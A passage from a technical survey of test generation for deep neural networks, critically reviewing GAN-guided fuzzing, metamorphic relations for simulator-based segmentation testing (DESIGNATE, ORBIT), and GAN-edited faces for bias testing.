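| CAGFuzz | 46.2% | 79.3% | 93.2% | 894 |

DeepXplore had the highest coverage on two of the three networks but found by far the fewest errors. A gradient-based method that left coverage unchanged on all three still found 162 errors. Some of the errors in the last column are probably false alarms, from digits that no longer look like the original digit, but false alarms only inflate a count, so they can't explain DeepXplore's low one. The coverage figures for LeNet-1, the smallest network, are also less impressive than they look. It has 52 neurons, so CAGFuzz's gain there is only four neurons.

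CAGFuzz found 1,898 errors across 6,000 altered images from three datasets. The experiments do not show that neuron coverage helped, because the team never ran the same loop without it. The round trip alone might have produced just as many errors.

Other researchers tested directly whether activating more neurons makes test sets more effective. They built over 2,000 sets of test images for digit, photograph and driving models, varying how strongly they pushed for higher neuron coverage. They judged each set by the faults it revealed, how natural its images looked and how varied the wrong answers were. Pushing coverage up made it harder to produce an effective set.

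Those images came from gradient-based attacks, so a GAN might behave differently, though the digit results above give little reason to expect it. The simple count may also be too crude. Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione accept that it may miss part of a network's logic and suggest combining several measures. TACTIC already uses a variant, and more recent measures follow paths through the network or focus on the neurons that matter most to a decision. Any of these could work better, but each needs to be tested by running the same search with and without the measure, an experiment that CAGFuzz lacks.

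Coverage seems useful for showing when a tester should look for more varied inputs, such as when a set of tests leaves most of a network inactive. But an input that activates three extra neurons isn't necessarily closer to revealing a fault.

### What CAGFuzz's retraining result measured

Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione's most striking claim in CAGFuzz is that they raised VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.72% to 97.25% by adding generated images to the training data. (Elsewhere the paper gives the starting accuracy as 86.84%.) The paper calls this an improvement of 12.14%, which is the relative increase and equals about 10.5 percentage points.

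The two accuracies come from different test sets. The team measured the first on the original test photographs alone. For the second, it retrained the model on the original training set plus 65% of the generated images, then tested it on the original test photographs plus the other 35%. The paper doesn't report the retrained model's accuracy on the original test photographs alone, which a user would most want to know.

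If retraining made no difference on the original photographs and the retrained model got every generated image right, generated images would need to make up about 79% of the mixed test set to raise accuracy to 97.25%. The paper does not report the proportion, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain, if any, applies to real photographs.

For VGG-19, the paper gives enough figures for a fairer comparison. The original model scored 77.26% on the ordinary test set and 75.86% on the mixed one, while the retrained model scored 95.96% on the mixed one, a gain of about 20 points. But CAGFuzz makes several near-copies of each image, and the paper doesn't explain how they were divided between training and testing. If copies of the same photograph ended up in both sets, the retrained model had already been trained on near-copies of much of the test set.

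A smaller experiment gives better evidence about real images. The team trained the digit networks on ten images per digit, then added one generated image for each. LeNet-1's average accuracy rose from 59% to 72.6%, and the other two digit networks also improved. The test set had four images per digit, so LeNet-1's gain was between five and six more correct answers out of 40. With so little training data, almost any sensible extra images might help. However, in another comparison where each tool supplied the same number of extra images, models retrained with CAGFuzz's images were the most accurate, so having more data may not fully explain the improvement.

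### Changing features inside the generator

CAGFuzz generates images before it uses the tested model. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) use the tested model to decide how the generator should change an image.

The generator is BigGAN, a *conditional* GAN, which takes a class label $y$ as well as a latent vector $z$. Given the label "palace", it generates an image of a palace, and changing the latent vector gives a different palace. The source input is therefore a generated image, and it needs no manual labelling provided that the image matches the label BigGAN was given.

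BigGAN builds the image in 18 layers. Early layers control coarse properties such as an object's shape and colour, and later ones control edges and textures, according to the team's earlier paper, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020). Dunn and colleagues alter the image by adding small numbers to the outputs of these layers as the image takes shape. If $g_i$ is layer $i$ and $o_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before it, then

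$$o_i = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the added change. The search for failures used only the first six layers, because coarse features are easier for people to recognise. Because later layers respond to the change, the picture usually stays coherent. When a dog moves across a lawn, for example, the later layers can fill in the grass where it was standing.

The search starts with every $p_i$ at zero and an image that the tested classifier gets right. Suppose the aim is to make the classifier call a palace a castle. The search uses gradients to work out how each added number affects the classifier's answer, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce

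$$L(p) = \max_{y \neq t} f_y(x_p) - f_t(x_p) + c.$$

Here $x_p$ is the altered image, $f_y$ is the classifier's confidence in class $y$, $t$ is the wrong class the search targets, and $c$ is a margin. With an invented margin of 0.2, confidence of 0.55 in "castle" and 0.40 in "palace" gives $L = 0.05$, so the search continues. When those confidences are 0.65 and 0.30, $L$ is −0.15 and the search stops. Generating a test took 0.8 minutes on average.

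Dunn and colleagues explicitly assume that the correct label stays the same if the total size of the added changes is below a limit $\epsilon$. This assumption has the form of a metamorphic relation, though they don't call it one, with the unaltered image as the source input and the altered one as the follow-up. In practice they did not penalise large changes, because a search that starts with no changes usually finds a failure while the changes are still small. People in an earlier experiment agreed that the original label still applied in about 80% of cases, so a sizeable minority of the failures are probably false alarms.

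### Finding faults that someone has planted

To check whether the method reveals real faults, Dunn and colleagues created some. They trained classifiers on deliberately biased sets of several hundred images, so that one learned to tell palaces from castles by the sky. Then they generated 200 tests for each classifier, half in each direction, and looked at how each image had changed. If the sky clouded over as "palace" turned into "castle", the test counted as evidence of the planted fault. These are five of the eight faults:

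| Planted rule | Tests showing it, first class to second | Tests showing it, second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Orange if leaves are present, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |

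Dunn and colleagues think the search rarely added leaves to lemons because BigGAN rarely generates lemons with leaves. If so, this method would tend to miss a serious fault involving leafy lemons. When a GAN-based search finds no failures, the reason may be the GAN's limits rather than the absence of faults in the model.

Members of the team judged whether each image showed the planted fault, and they knew which fault to look for. The experiment also lacks a useful control. BigGAN may associate castles with cloudy skies, so the sky might sometimes darken even when the tested classifier has no planted rule. Running the same search on a classifier without the rule and counting the cloudy skies would show how often this happens, but the paper gives no such count. Without one, the low percentages, such as those for mugs and cups, are especially hard to interpret.

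Dunn and colleagues then tested EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of the time, with the same pairs of classes. They generated at least 200 failing tests for every pair. This time they found no simple rule about skies or leaves in the images, and they concluded that the classifier relied on features that do not match human concepts.

That may well be true, but it makes the failures harder to check. If the model changes its answer to "castle" when a cloud appears, a person can see that the cloud should not have mattered. But if the walls and towers have changed slightly, calling the new answer a fault depends almost entirely on the claim that the building is still a palace, and palaces and castles already look alike.

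The images don't always look real, and Dunn and colleagues argue that they don't need to. If a classifier recognises an odd-looking palace but changes its answer when clouds appear, it is relying on the wrong features. This is a good argument when the tester wants to know what a classifier relies on, but it is less useful for estimating how often the classifier will fail in use, where such odd-looking images are rare.

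### Searching only the latent vector

A simpler method changes only the latent vector, not the generator's layers. *SINVAD* (2020) does this with a variational autoencoder instead of a GAN. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) later expanded that work.

Testers use a generator because the space of possible images is too large to search directly. A 28 by 28 grey image with 256 shades per pixel can take about $10^{1888}$ forms, and nearly all of them look like static. *SINVAD* notes that earlier tools avoided this problem by making small changes to existing images, as in metamorphic testing. Another option is to search the latent vectors of a variational autoencoder, which mostly produce images that resemble its training data. The search can change a vector slightly, decode it into an image, run the tested model on that image, and keep the change if the model moves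 closer to a mistake.

Any search of this kind that starts from a labelled image relies on the relation that nearby latent vectors produce images with the same label. This relation holds only for small steps, because large ones can turn one numeral into another. A good classifier should change its answer at the same point where a person would change the label. A search that rewards changed answers will therefore tend to collect images near that boundary, including some whose correct label has changed.

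The method can use generators other than the autoencoder. *SINVAD* originally covered handwritten digits and house numbers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) replaced its autoencoder with BigGAN, which Dunn and colleagues also used, to compare test generators on ImageNet. However, the generator must be able to produce realistic images for the task. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020), which compared random sampling of latent vectors with a directed search, reports that its generators could not do this reliably for some of the higher-dimensional tasks.

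Dunn and colleagues object that a search over latent vectors can change far fewer kinds of feature than a search through the generator's layers. A latent search leaves the layers fixed, so it can reach only images that the generator would produce by itself. Adding numbers partway through the generator makes other images possible, including combinations of features that no latent vector gives. But the generator wasn't trained to make those images look right, so a tester who cares most about plausible inputs might reasonably prefer the latent search.

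### Training the generator to cause failures

The tools described so far use a generator trained without information about the tested model. A tester can also build the search for useful tests into the generator's training, so that the generator tends to produce them from the start.

*FuzzGAN* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts with an *auxiliary-classifier* GAN, which, like BigGAN, generates images of a requested class. Its discriminator also predicts each image's class, and the generator learns to make that prediction match the request. FuzzGAN also trains the generator to make the tested model fail and to activate more of that model's neurons.

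FuzzGAN needs no existing image to start from. Han and colleagues see this as an advantage because altered copies of existing images tend to lack variety and can drift away from the kind of data the model was built for. Without a source input, however, there is no metamorphic relation in the usual sense. The expected answer is instead the class given to the generator. This tacitly assumes that the generated image shows that class, an assumption that training can undermine. The generator does well when its discriminator classifies an image as a 3 and the tested model classifies it as something else. The image could be a clear 3 that exposes a fault, or a bad 3 that only the discriminator classifies as a 3.

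Han and colleagues tried FuzzGAN on two classifiers with standard designs. They report realistic, varied and valid images, high neuron coverage, and better performance after retraining. FuzzGAN was trained partly to increase coverage, so high coverage is expected if training worked and is weak evidence that the tests are good at finding faults.

*MTGAN* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also uses a GAN to extend a set of test images for classifiers, based on the idea that adversarial examples can serve as test cases. The summary of the work doesn't mention a metamorphic relation, but this idea implies one, because an adversarial example counts as a failed test only if its correct label is the same as the original image's.

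*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of training with a loop much like CAGFuzz's, and also uses neuron coverage to guide the search. One difference is how it chooses images to alter. It draws 20 candidates at random, picks the one least like any already chosen, and repeats this until it has 100 images.

The generator $G$ then produces a small change $G(x)$ to add to each image $x$. Its training combines three losses, for causing failures, for looking real and for keeping the change small:

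$$L_{total} = \lambda_{adv} L_{adv} + \lambda_{gan} L_{GAN} + \lambda_{reg} L_{reg}.$$

The $\lambda$ values set how much each loss counts, and start at 1, 1 and 0.1. The loss for causing failures is

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0, \; C(x + G(x)) - C(x) + \kappa)\big],$$

where $C$ is the tested model's confidence in its predicted class and $\kappa$ is the drop in confidence that the generator must achieve. If the model is 95% confident in the original and $\kappa$ is 0.3 (an invented value), the loss reaches zero once confidence falls to 65%. A model that is 65% confident in the right answer is still right, so the generator can meet this target without breaking the relation that the label should stay the same. That relation is tacit here too, and AdapFuzzer protects it by keeping the changes small and preferring the altered images most similar to their originals.

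AdapFuzzer also adjusts the weights while it runs, but the paper's description of this is inconsistent. According to the text, the program puts more emphasis on causing failures when too few tests succeed. In the pseudocode, it instead increases the penalty on large changes, which should make failures rarer.

The main results have a bigger problem. Dan and colleagues report the number of adversarial inputs and the neuron coverage for five tools on six models, and in all 30 cases the two figures have the same digit after the decimal point. On VGG-19, for instance, AdapFuzzer has 465.2 adversarial inputs and 35.2% coverage. Separate measurements would almost never match like this, so there may have been a copying error, and readers can't rely on the comparison until someone explains the match.

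Retraining improved accuracy much less than it did with CAGFuzz. Dan and colleagues added 2,000 generated images to each model's training data and report accuracy gains of about 1.2% on a test set of 1,000 test cases and 2,000 real-world samples.

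## Can a metamorphic relation guide the search when correct answers are unknown?

CAGFuzz and AdapFuzzer start from labelled images. A simulator can instead generate any number of new scenes and, for some tasks, supply the correct answer for each. DESIGNATE, the system by Attaoui and colleagues that makes simulator images look real, depends on those answers. Its successor, ORBIT, replaces them with a metamorphic relation, so testers can use simulators that supply no answers.

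### Searching a simulator for scenes that a network misreads

Both systems test networks that perform semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or building. DESIGNATE's first test subject was DeepLabV3, a segmentation network that had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken mostly in German cities. The simulator was Microsoft's AirSim, whose streets look like American suburbs. A network might fail on those streets only because they look wrong, so DESIGNATE converts each scene before testing:

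1. The search chooses a position and direction for the car.
2. AirSim draws the view from there, along with a segmentation map, in which the colour of each pixel shows what kind of object it belongs to.
3. A GAN called Pix2PixHD turns the map into a realistic street image.
4. DeepLabV3 segments the realistic image, and DESIGNATE compares the result with AirSim's map.

UNIT and CycleGAN learn from two unmatched collections of images, but Pix2PixHD needs matched pairs. Cityscapes provides them because its training photographs come with segmentation maps. DeepLabV3 learned to turn those photographs into maps, and Pix2PixHD learned to do the reverse.

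DESIGNATE assumes that the simulated scene and the realistic image share one correct answer. This has the form of a metamorphic relation in which the output should stay the same when the image changes. However, DESIGNATE uses AirSim's map as the correct answer for the realistic image and checks the network's output against it, rather than comparing two outputs. If Pix2PixHD leaves a car out of the realistic image, DESIGNATE counts the network's failure to label that car as an error.

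The score for each image is the *intersection over union* for cars,

$$IoU_{car} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of pixels that both the map and the network label as car, $FP$ the number that only the network does, and $FN$ the number that only the map does. A perfect segmentation scores 1, and a network that finds none of the car pixels scores 0.

The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals. It keeps a population of 12 scenes, combines and randomly alters them to make new ones, and repeats this for 100 generations. It favours scenes that the network segments badly and that differ from those already saved. Like CAGFuzz, it compares images by the lists of numbers that an existing image-recognition network produces for them. If a new image is too close to a saved one, it replaces the saved image only if the network segments the new one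 worse. Otherwise, the new image is not saved.

DESIGNATE also tries to remove images that do not match their maps. It runs DeepLabV3 on both AirSim's original image and the GAN's realistic version, and discards the scene if the network scores over 0.1 higher on the original. A network trained on photographs should do better on the realistic version, so a lower score suggests that the GAN's image does not match its map. The check is sensible, but it also discards real failures in which realistic detail confuses the network.

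### How DESIGNATE compares with TACTIC and DeepJanus

Attaoui and colleagues applied five kinds of weather to 220 Cityscapes photographs to compare their method with TACTIC, which searches for the weather that most disrupts a model. The other main comparison was with DeepJanus, which searches a simulator for pairs of nearly identical scenes where the network gets one right and the other wrong. They ran DeepJanus with and without the GAN. They also retrained DeepLabV3 on each method's images and tested it on 500 real Cityscapes photographs.

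| Method | Median car score on its images | A quarter of its images score at or below | Median on real photographs after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Random scenes with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

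DESIGNATE found far more complete failures than the others. On at least a quarter of its images, the network labeled no car pixels correctly. DeepJanus had a slightly lower median, but Attaoui and colleagues found that most of its failures involved distant cars only a few pixels wide, which hardly matter to a driver. Adding the GAN made those cars disappear, and DeepJanus then did no better than random scenes.

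The TACTIC figures are harder to trust. Attaoui and colleagues report that its rain and daytime snow images had median scores of only 0.10, because the cars were no longer visible. None of these images scored above 0.36. If they made up two fifths of TACTIC's 1,100 images, as the set-up implies, at least a quarter of all the images must have scored below 0.75. The summary figures seem to leave out most of the rain and daytime snow images. Excluding them may make the comparison fairer, since an image without visible cars is a bad test of car detection, but the paper doesn't explain this.

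DESIGNATE's scores of 0 are also puzzling. Because of the filter, any saved image on which the network scored 0 must come from a scene where it also scored at most 0.1 on AirSim's picture. A search using only AirSim's pictures should therefore have found such scenes easily, but the network scored 0.21 or less on only about 5% of that search's images. Either the filter didn't work as described, or the search without the GAN was unusually unlucky.

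The retraining result is more convincing, partly because the test photographs were real, unlike most of CAGFuzz's. DeepLabV3's median score rose from 0.82 to 0.90 with DESIGNATE's images, compared with 0.84 after the same amount of extra training on the original data alone. The worst cases improved most, with the 5th-percentile score (the score that 5% of photographs fall below) rising from 0 to 0.34, while every other method left it at 0. The improvement also supports the assumption that a realistic image shares its map's correct answer, at least for most images, since training on badly mismatched maps would probably have made the network worse.

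The second test subject was a version of DeepLabV3 that labels soil, sand, bedrock and rocks in photographs of Mars. Attaoui and colleagues built a simulator for it, called MarsSim, as part of a project with the European Space Agency. Searching MarsSim without the GAN gave lower scores than DESIGNATE. The team attributed these lower scores, which could otherwise indicate better testing, to the simulator's crude pictures. The retraining results support that explanation. Retraining on the simulator's pictures raised the median score on real Mars photographs from 0.44 to 0.46, while retraining on DESIGNATE's raised it to 0.53.

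### Replacing the correct answer with a mirrored image

MarsSim produces segmentation maps because its builders added that feature, but many simulators lack it. PANGU, which space companies use to simulate planets and asteroids, can't produce the maps directly, and adding the feature would be expensive for a small company.

Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, therefore changed the score that guides the search. ORBIT makes a realistic image $I$, mirrors it left to right to get $I_{flip}$, and runs the tested network $P$ on both. The segmentation of the mirrored image should be the mirrored segmentation of the original. The score is the overlap between the two:

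$$F_{flip}(I) = mIoU\big(P(I)^T, \, P(I_{flip})\big),$$

where $P(I)^T$ is the mirrored segmentation of the original image. The search looks for images with a low score. It doesn't need a pass mark, because it only has to know which of two scenes breaks the relation more badly.

The *mean* intersection over union, or mIoU, calculates the overlap separately for each class and averages the results. Take an image that is a single row of six pixels, showing three of rock and then three of sand:

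- The network segments the original correctly as rock, rock, rock, sand, sand, sand.
- Mirrored, that becomes sand, sand, sand, rock, rock, rock.
- On the mirrored image, the network instead gives sand, sand, sand, sand, rock, rock.

Both versions label the same two pixels as rock, and three pixels are labeled rock in at least one version, so the overlap for rock is 2/3. The overlap for sand is 3/4, which makes the average about 0.71. Because each class counts equally, a small rock can affect the score as much as a wide stretch of sand.

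This relation is safer than the weather relations for steering because snow may change the correct way to drive, but mirroring an image does not change which parts of it are rock and which are sand. If the two segmentations disagree about a pixel, at least one of them is wrong. In the example, though, the network segmented the original image perfectly and made its mistake on the mirrored one, but ORBIT saves the original.

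The opposite problem is more serious. If the network labelled all six pixels as sand in both versions, the two segmentations would match exactly and the search would move on, even though each has an mIoU of only 0.25 against the correct answer. A search guided by this relation tends to avoid mistakes that the network makes consistently, such as labelling a certain kind of bedrock as sand.

ORBIT has three alternative scores. One uses another metamorphic relation, which requires the segmentation to stay the same after the tester adds random noise to the image. The other two use no relation. *Surprise adequacy* measures how far the network's internal activity is from anything seen in training, and *Monte Carlo dropout* measures how much the output varies when random neurons are switched off.

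### What the Mars experiment found

Attaoui and Pastore tested ORBIT on the Mars network, with ten runs per method. They needed correct answers to judge whether the relation had led the search to real mistakes, so in the first two experiments they made the images from MarsSim's maps with Pix2PixHD, as in DESIGNATE, but kept the maps out of the score that guided the search. They then measured the network's mIoU against the maps, so lower figures in the first column below mean worse failures. The other columns give the network's mIoU on 966 real Mars photographs after retraining.

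| Images from | Median mIoU on the images | Median after retraining | 5th percentile after retraining | Top quarter at or above, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror relation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Noise relation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Surprise adequacy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| DESIGNATE (correct answers) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
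| Random scenes | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| None, extra training only | – | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| None, original network | – | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The mirror relation did at least as well as the correct answers. The effect size is the chance that an image from one method scores higher than an image from another, so 0.5 means no difference. Against random scenes it was 0.31, a medium effect in favour of the mirror relation. Against DESIGNATE it was 0.45, which is negligible. A mirrored image seems to have been a good substitute for the correct answer here, though the difference between 0.44 and 0.50 does not show that it is better.

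However, the original network's median on the real test set was also 0.44, so the search found scenes about as hard as real photographs of Mars. Random MarsSim scenes were easier than both. The search is still useful to a team that can't collect more photographs from Mars, but comparing it only with random scenes makes it look more impressive than it is.

ORBIT's images were also much more varied than random ones. The typical distance from an image to its nearest neighbour was 12.9 for the mirror relation and 5.9 for random scenes. But ORBIT saves a new image only if it is more than 12 away from every saved one, a rule the random method didn't have. Applying the same rule to random scenes would show how much of the variety comes from the search.

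The poor result for Monte Carlo dropout may be partly due to an error. The search minimises the score, but the printed formula gives the highest dropout score when the network is least certain, so a search that followed it would look for images on which the network is confident. The surprise formula has the same problem. The program may have reversed both scores, but until someone checks, the table is weak evidence that the mirror relation beats uncertainty measures.

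### What retraining gained

Retraining with images from the mirror relation raised the network's median on real photographs from 0.44 to 0.50. Extra training without generated images raised it to 0.47, and retraining with random scenes raised it to 0.49, so the search added about 0.01. DESIGNATE did slightly better, at 0.53.

Attaoui and Pastore put more weight on the worst cases, arguing that the most dangerous mistakes happen there. The 5th percentile was 0.20 with the mirror relation and 0.11 with random scenes. But the original network scored 0.01, and extra training alone raised that to 0.17, so most of the improvement over the original didn't need ORBIT. Every retrained network also got worse on the photographs that the original handled best. The top quarter fell from 0.77 to 0.67 with the mirror relation. A rover team would want to know which photographs got worse before installing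 the new version.

Retraining also requires labels, which ORBIT does not provide. In this experiment, the labels could come from MarsSim's maps. With a simulator that has no maps, engineers would have to label the saved images by hand. Attaoui and Pastore argue that this is still cheaper than collecting and labelling real images, because the search has already picked out images that are likely to cause failures. Engineers who only want to know when the network fails can group similar images and label only about five from each group.

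### Removing the maps from image generation

The third experiment is closest to how testers would use ORBIT. Pix2PixHD needs maps as input, and this experiment had none, so Attaoui and Pastore replaced it with a CycleGAN that turns MarsSim's pictures directly into realistic ones. They trained it on about 15,000 simulated pictures and 16,000 real photographs.

CycleGAN and Pix2PixHD gave almost the same results. For the mirror relation, the median score that guided the search was 0.47 with CycleGAN and 0.48 with Pix2PixHD. After retraining, the medians on real photographs were 0.51 and 0.50. Attaoui and Pastore describe CycleGAN as the better choice for retraining, but a difference of 0.01 is too small to support that. The paper does not make clear which labels went with CycleGAN's images.

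They then checked whether the two GANs led the search to the same kinds of scene. They sorted the scenes found with the mirror relation into 26 groups, and all but a few groups contained scenes from both GANs. They grouped the scenes by MarsSim's maps because grouping the images themselves would have sorted them mainly by colour. The check therefore shows that both searches visited similar places in the simulator, but not that CycleGAN's images still contained what the simulator had drawn there, such as small rocks, which a GAN may drop.

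The experiment could not measure how badly the network segmented CycleGAN's images, because MarsSim's maps might not match them. All the evidence that the mirror relation finds real mistakes therefore comes from images made with maps. A few hundred hand-labelled CycleGAN images would make it possible to check whether the relation finds real mistakes on those images too.

The Mars network had not been trained on mirrored images, so it might have broken the relation on almost every image, whatever the scene. Attaoui and Pastore therefore trained a copy for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data), with half of the images mirrored, and used that copy to calculate the relation's score. The reported failures seem to be the original network's, which would mean that the score guiding the search came from a different network than the one being tested. Many networks are already trained on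 mirrored images and would not need this extra training.

All these results come from one network and one simulator. In *DESIGNATOR*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) have since combined MarsSim and DESIGNATE in a single toolset, which should make it easier for other groups to try the method on their own networks.

### Relations as search targets without a GAN

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses broken relations to guide a search inside a simulator, without making the images more realistic. It tests InterFuser, the driving system that ran red lights in the diffusion experiments by Baresi and colleagues. The paper's tool, CoCoMEGA, evolves a population of traffic scenes alongside a population of changes to make to them, such as adding a pedestrian. It pairs a scene with a change, simulates the drive with and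 without the change, and scores the pair by how badly the car breaks the relation. For example, if the car should slow down by at least 20% when a pedestrian appears, a pair in which it speeds up scores higher than one in which it slows by 15%.

Each search could run up to 200 simulations, at about two minutes each. Averaged over many settings for how severe and how distinct a violation had to be to count, CoCoMEGA found 87% more violations than random search and 83% more than a standard genetic algorithm. The counts were small. At one middle setting, CoCoMEGA found 3.8 violations per run and random search found 2.1. When mild violations counted but had to be very different from each other, random search sometimes found more.

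None of the three methods found a case where changing the weather moved InterFuser's steering by more than one degree. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that InterFuser copes well with weather. It uses laser sensors as well as cameras, unlike the steering models that DeepRoad tested. But the simulator's weather may have been too mild, since built-in weather also caused few failures for Baresi and colleagues.

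The team's next tool, CoCoMagic, searches for cases where two versions of a driving system break a relation to different degrees. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, designed it to show what an update has changed. The search starts from scenes recorded in earlier drives and penalises new scenes that differ too much from them. Comparing two versions may also reduce false alarms. If a relation is too strict, both versions will often break it by a similar amount, so the difference will be close to zero.

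Search can also choose the relations themselves. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) uses search to pick groups of relations for testing language models.

The most recent example, *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026), tests models that might help underwater robots collect rubbish. It uses NSGA-II to look for the smallest rotations, zooms, shifts and other changes to a photograph that most alter a model's output. The team tested two older open models on 30 photographs. For CLIP, which gives each label a confidence score, NSGA-II did better than random search on 16 photographs and worse on 1. For BLIP, which counted the objects in each category, it did better on 11 and worse on 7.

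Zooming alone accounted for 38% of the violations the search found in BLIP. Yousaf and colleagues treat any change in the number of objects as a violation, and they allow the picture to be enlarged by up to 30%. If the frame stays the same size, the largest zoom cuts off about 41% of the original picture, including any fish or bottles near the edge. A lower object count from BLIP would then be correct but would still be counted as a violation. Mirroring avoids this problem because it keeps the whole picture in view.

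## How are GAN-edited faces and records used to test for bias?

A fairness test changes a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or skin tone, and checks whether the model's decision changes too. A GAN can supply the faces or personal records to compare. The main difficulty is that an edit may also change something else. The same problem occurs in other image tests, where zooming into a photograph of rubbish on the seabed can cut off a bottle.

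### A norm written as a metamorphic relation

Let $T$ be an edit that changes only the protected attribute of a person $x$, and let $M$ be the tested model's decision. The relation is

$$M(T(x)) = M(x).$$

This is a metamorphic relation in which $T$ changes the input and the output should stay the same. Unlike the relations for sines or weather, it is a norm for how a model should treat people, so past data can't refute it. If a bank's old decisions favoured men, a model could predict those decisions accurately and still break the relation.

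People can also disagree about which norm a fairness test should apply. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) argues that communities bring different values to a fairness test, and that testers should treat the resulting conflicts as part of their work.

Most researchers who use GANs to test for bias do not call the norm a metamorphic relation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, call the same equation "individual fairness". Others speak of counterfactuals, meaning what the model would have decided if the person had been different. Pu, Kuan and colleagues (2022) do use the term "metamorphic" in *Fairness Evaluation in Deepfake Detection Models using Metamorphic Testing*, but they draw makeup onto faces with ordinary image software. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025)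 uses it for edits to text.

The norm also has to suit the task. DeepFAIT, built by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, uses a CycleGAN to change the race or gender of a face and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. That relation is reasonable for one of the models it tests, which estimates age, but not for another, which recognises celebrities. If the CycleGAN turns a photograph of a white actor into a picture of a Black man, it would be reasonable for the model to stop recognising the actor, but DeepFAIT would count the changed answer as unfair.

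### Moving a face along one direction

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a classifier that predicts whether a face is smiling. They trained a GAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They then looked for a direction in the latent space that changes one attribute, such as makeup:

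1. An encoder estimates the latent vectors of 800 photographs labelled "heavy makeup" and 800 without that label.
2. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of vectors.
3. The direction $d$ is the vector of length 1 at right angles to that boundary.

Starting from a latent vector $z$, the generator produces a face $G(z)$ and an edited version $G(z + \lambda d)$. A positive $\lambda$ adds makeup and a negative one removes it. The average effect on the classifier's smile score $f$, which runs from 0 to 1, is

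$$S = \mathbb{E}_z[f(G(z + \lambda d)) - f(G(z))].$$

Score changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If one face's score rises from 0.45 to 0.60 and another's falls from 0.70 to 0.55 (invented figures), $S$ is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the first face's classification changes from "not smiling" to "smiling". Denton and colleagues therefore also count how many classifications change in each direction.

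They found that the classifier responded to several attributes, including makeup and apparent youth, even when the mouth looked almost the same. The pattern for makeup also appeared in real photographs, where the classifier wrongly predicted a smile for 19% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12% of those without it. But celebrities who wear heavy makeup also tend to differ in sex and hairstyle from those who don't, so we can't conclude from that comparison that makeup is the cause.

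The GAN only partly separates these attributes. When Denton and colleagues changed the makeup, the hair sometimes changed length or a beard appeared or disappeared. A large $S$ may therefore mean that the classifier responds to makeup or to hair. The team judged the images themselves and left a study with human raters to later work. They also chose not to edit CelebA's "Male" attribute, because the result would be a set of conventional features presented as gender itself.

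### What human annotators add

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested two classifiers that predict gender from a face. People labelled 5,000 faces from the generator StyleGAN2, and the team used those labels to find the directions.

The directions overlapped at first, so shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The team corrected this by removing the overlap. With only two attributes, where $n_h$ is the direction for hair length and $n_g$ the one for gender, the corrected hair direction is

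$$v_h = n_h - \frac{n_h \cdot n_g}{n_g \cdot n_g} \, n_g.$$

Since $v_h \cdot n_g = 0$, moving along $v_h$ doesn't change the gender score in the linear model. The picture can still change in ways that a linear model doesn't capture, so people also labelled the edited faces.

The edited faces came in 1,000 sets of eight, with each set covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators supplied about 520,000 judgments at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,200 in total. The team used these judgments as the correct answers, even when they differed from the attributes the generator was meant to produce. The test therefore needs labels, unlike most metamorphic tests. Its metamorphic relation is that changing skin tone should not change the error rate.

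The annotations exposed some unwanted changes, such as beards that appeared when the generator lengthened men's hair. To adjust for them, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j,$$

where each $x_j$ records whether a face has a certain attribute. The coefficient for dark skin estimates its effect when the other annotated attributes stay fixed.

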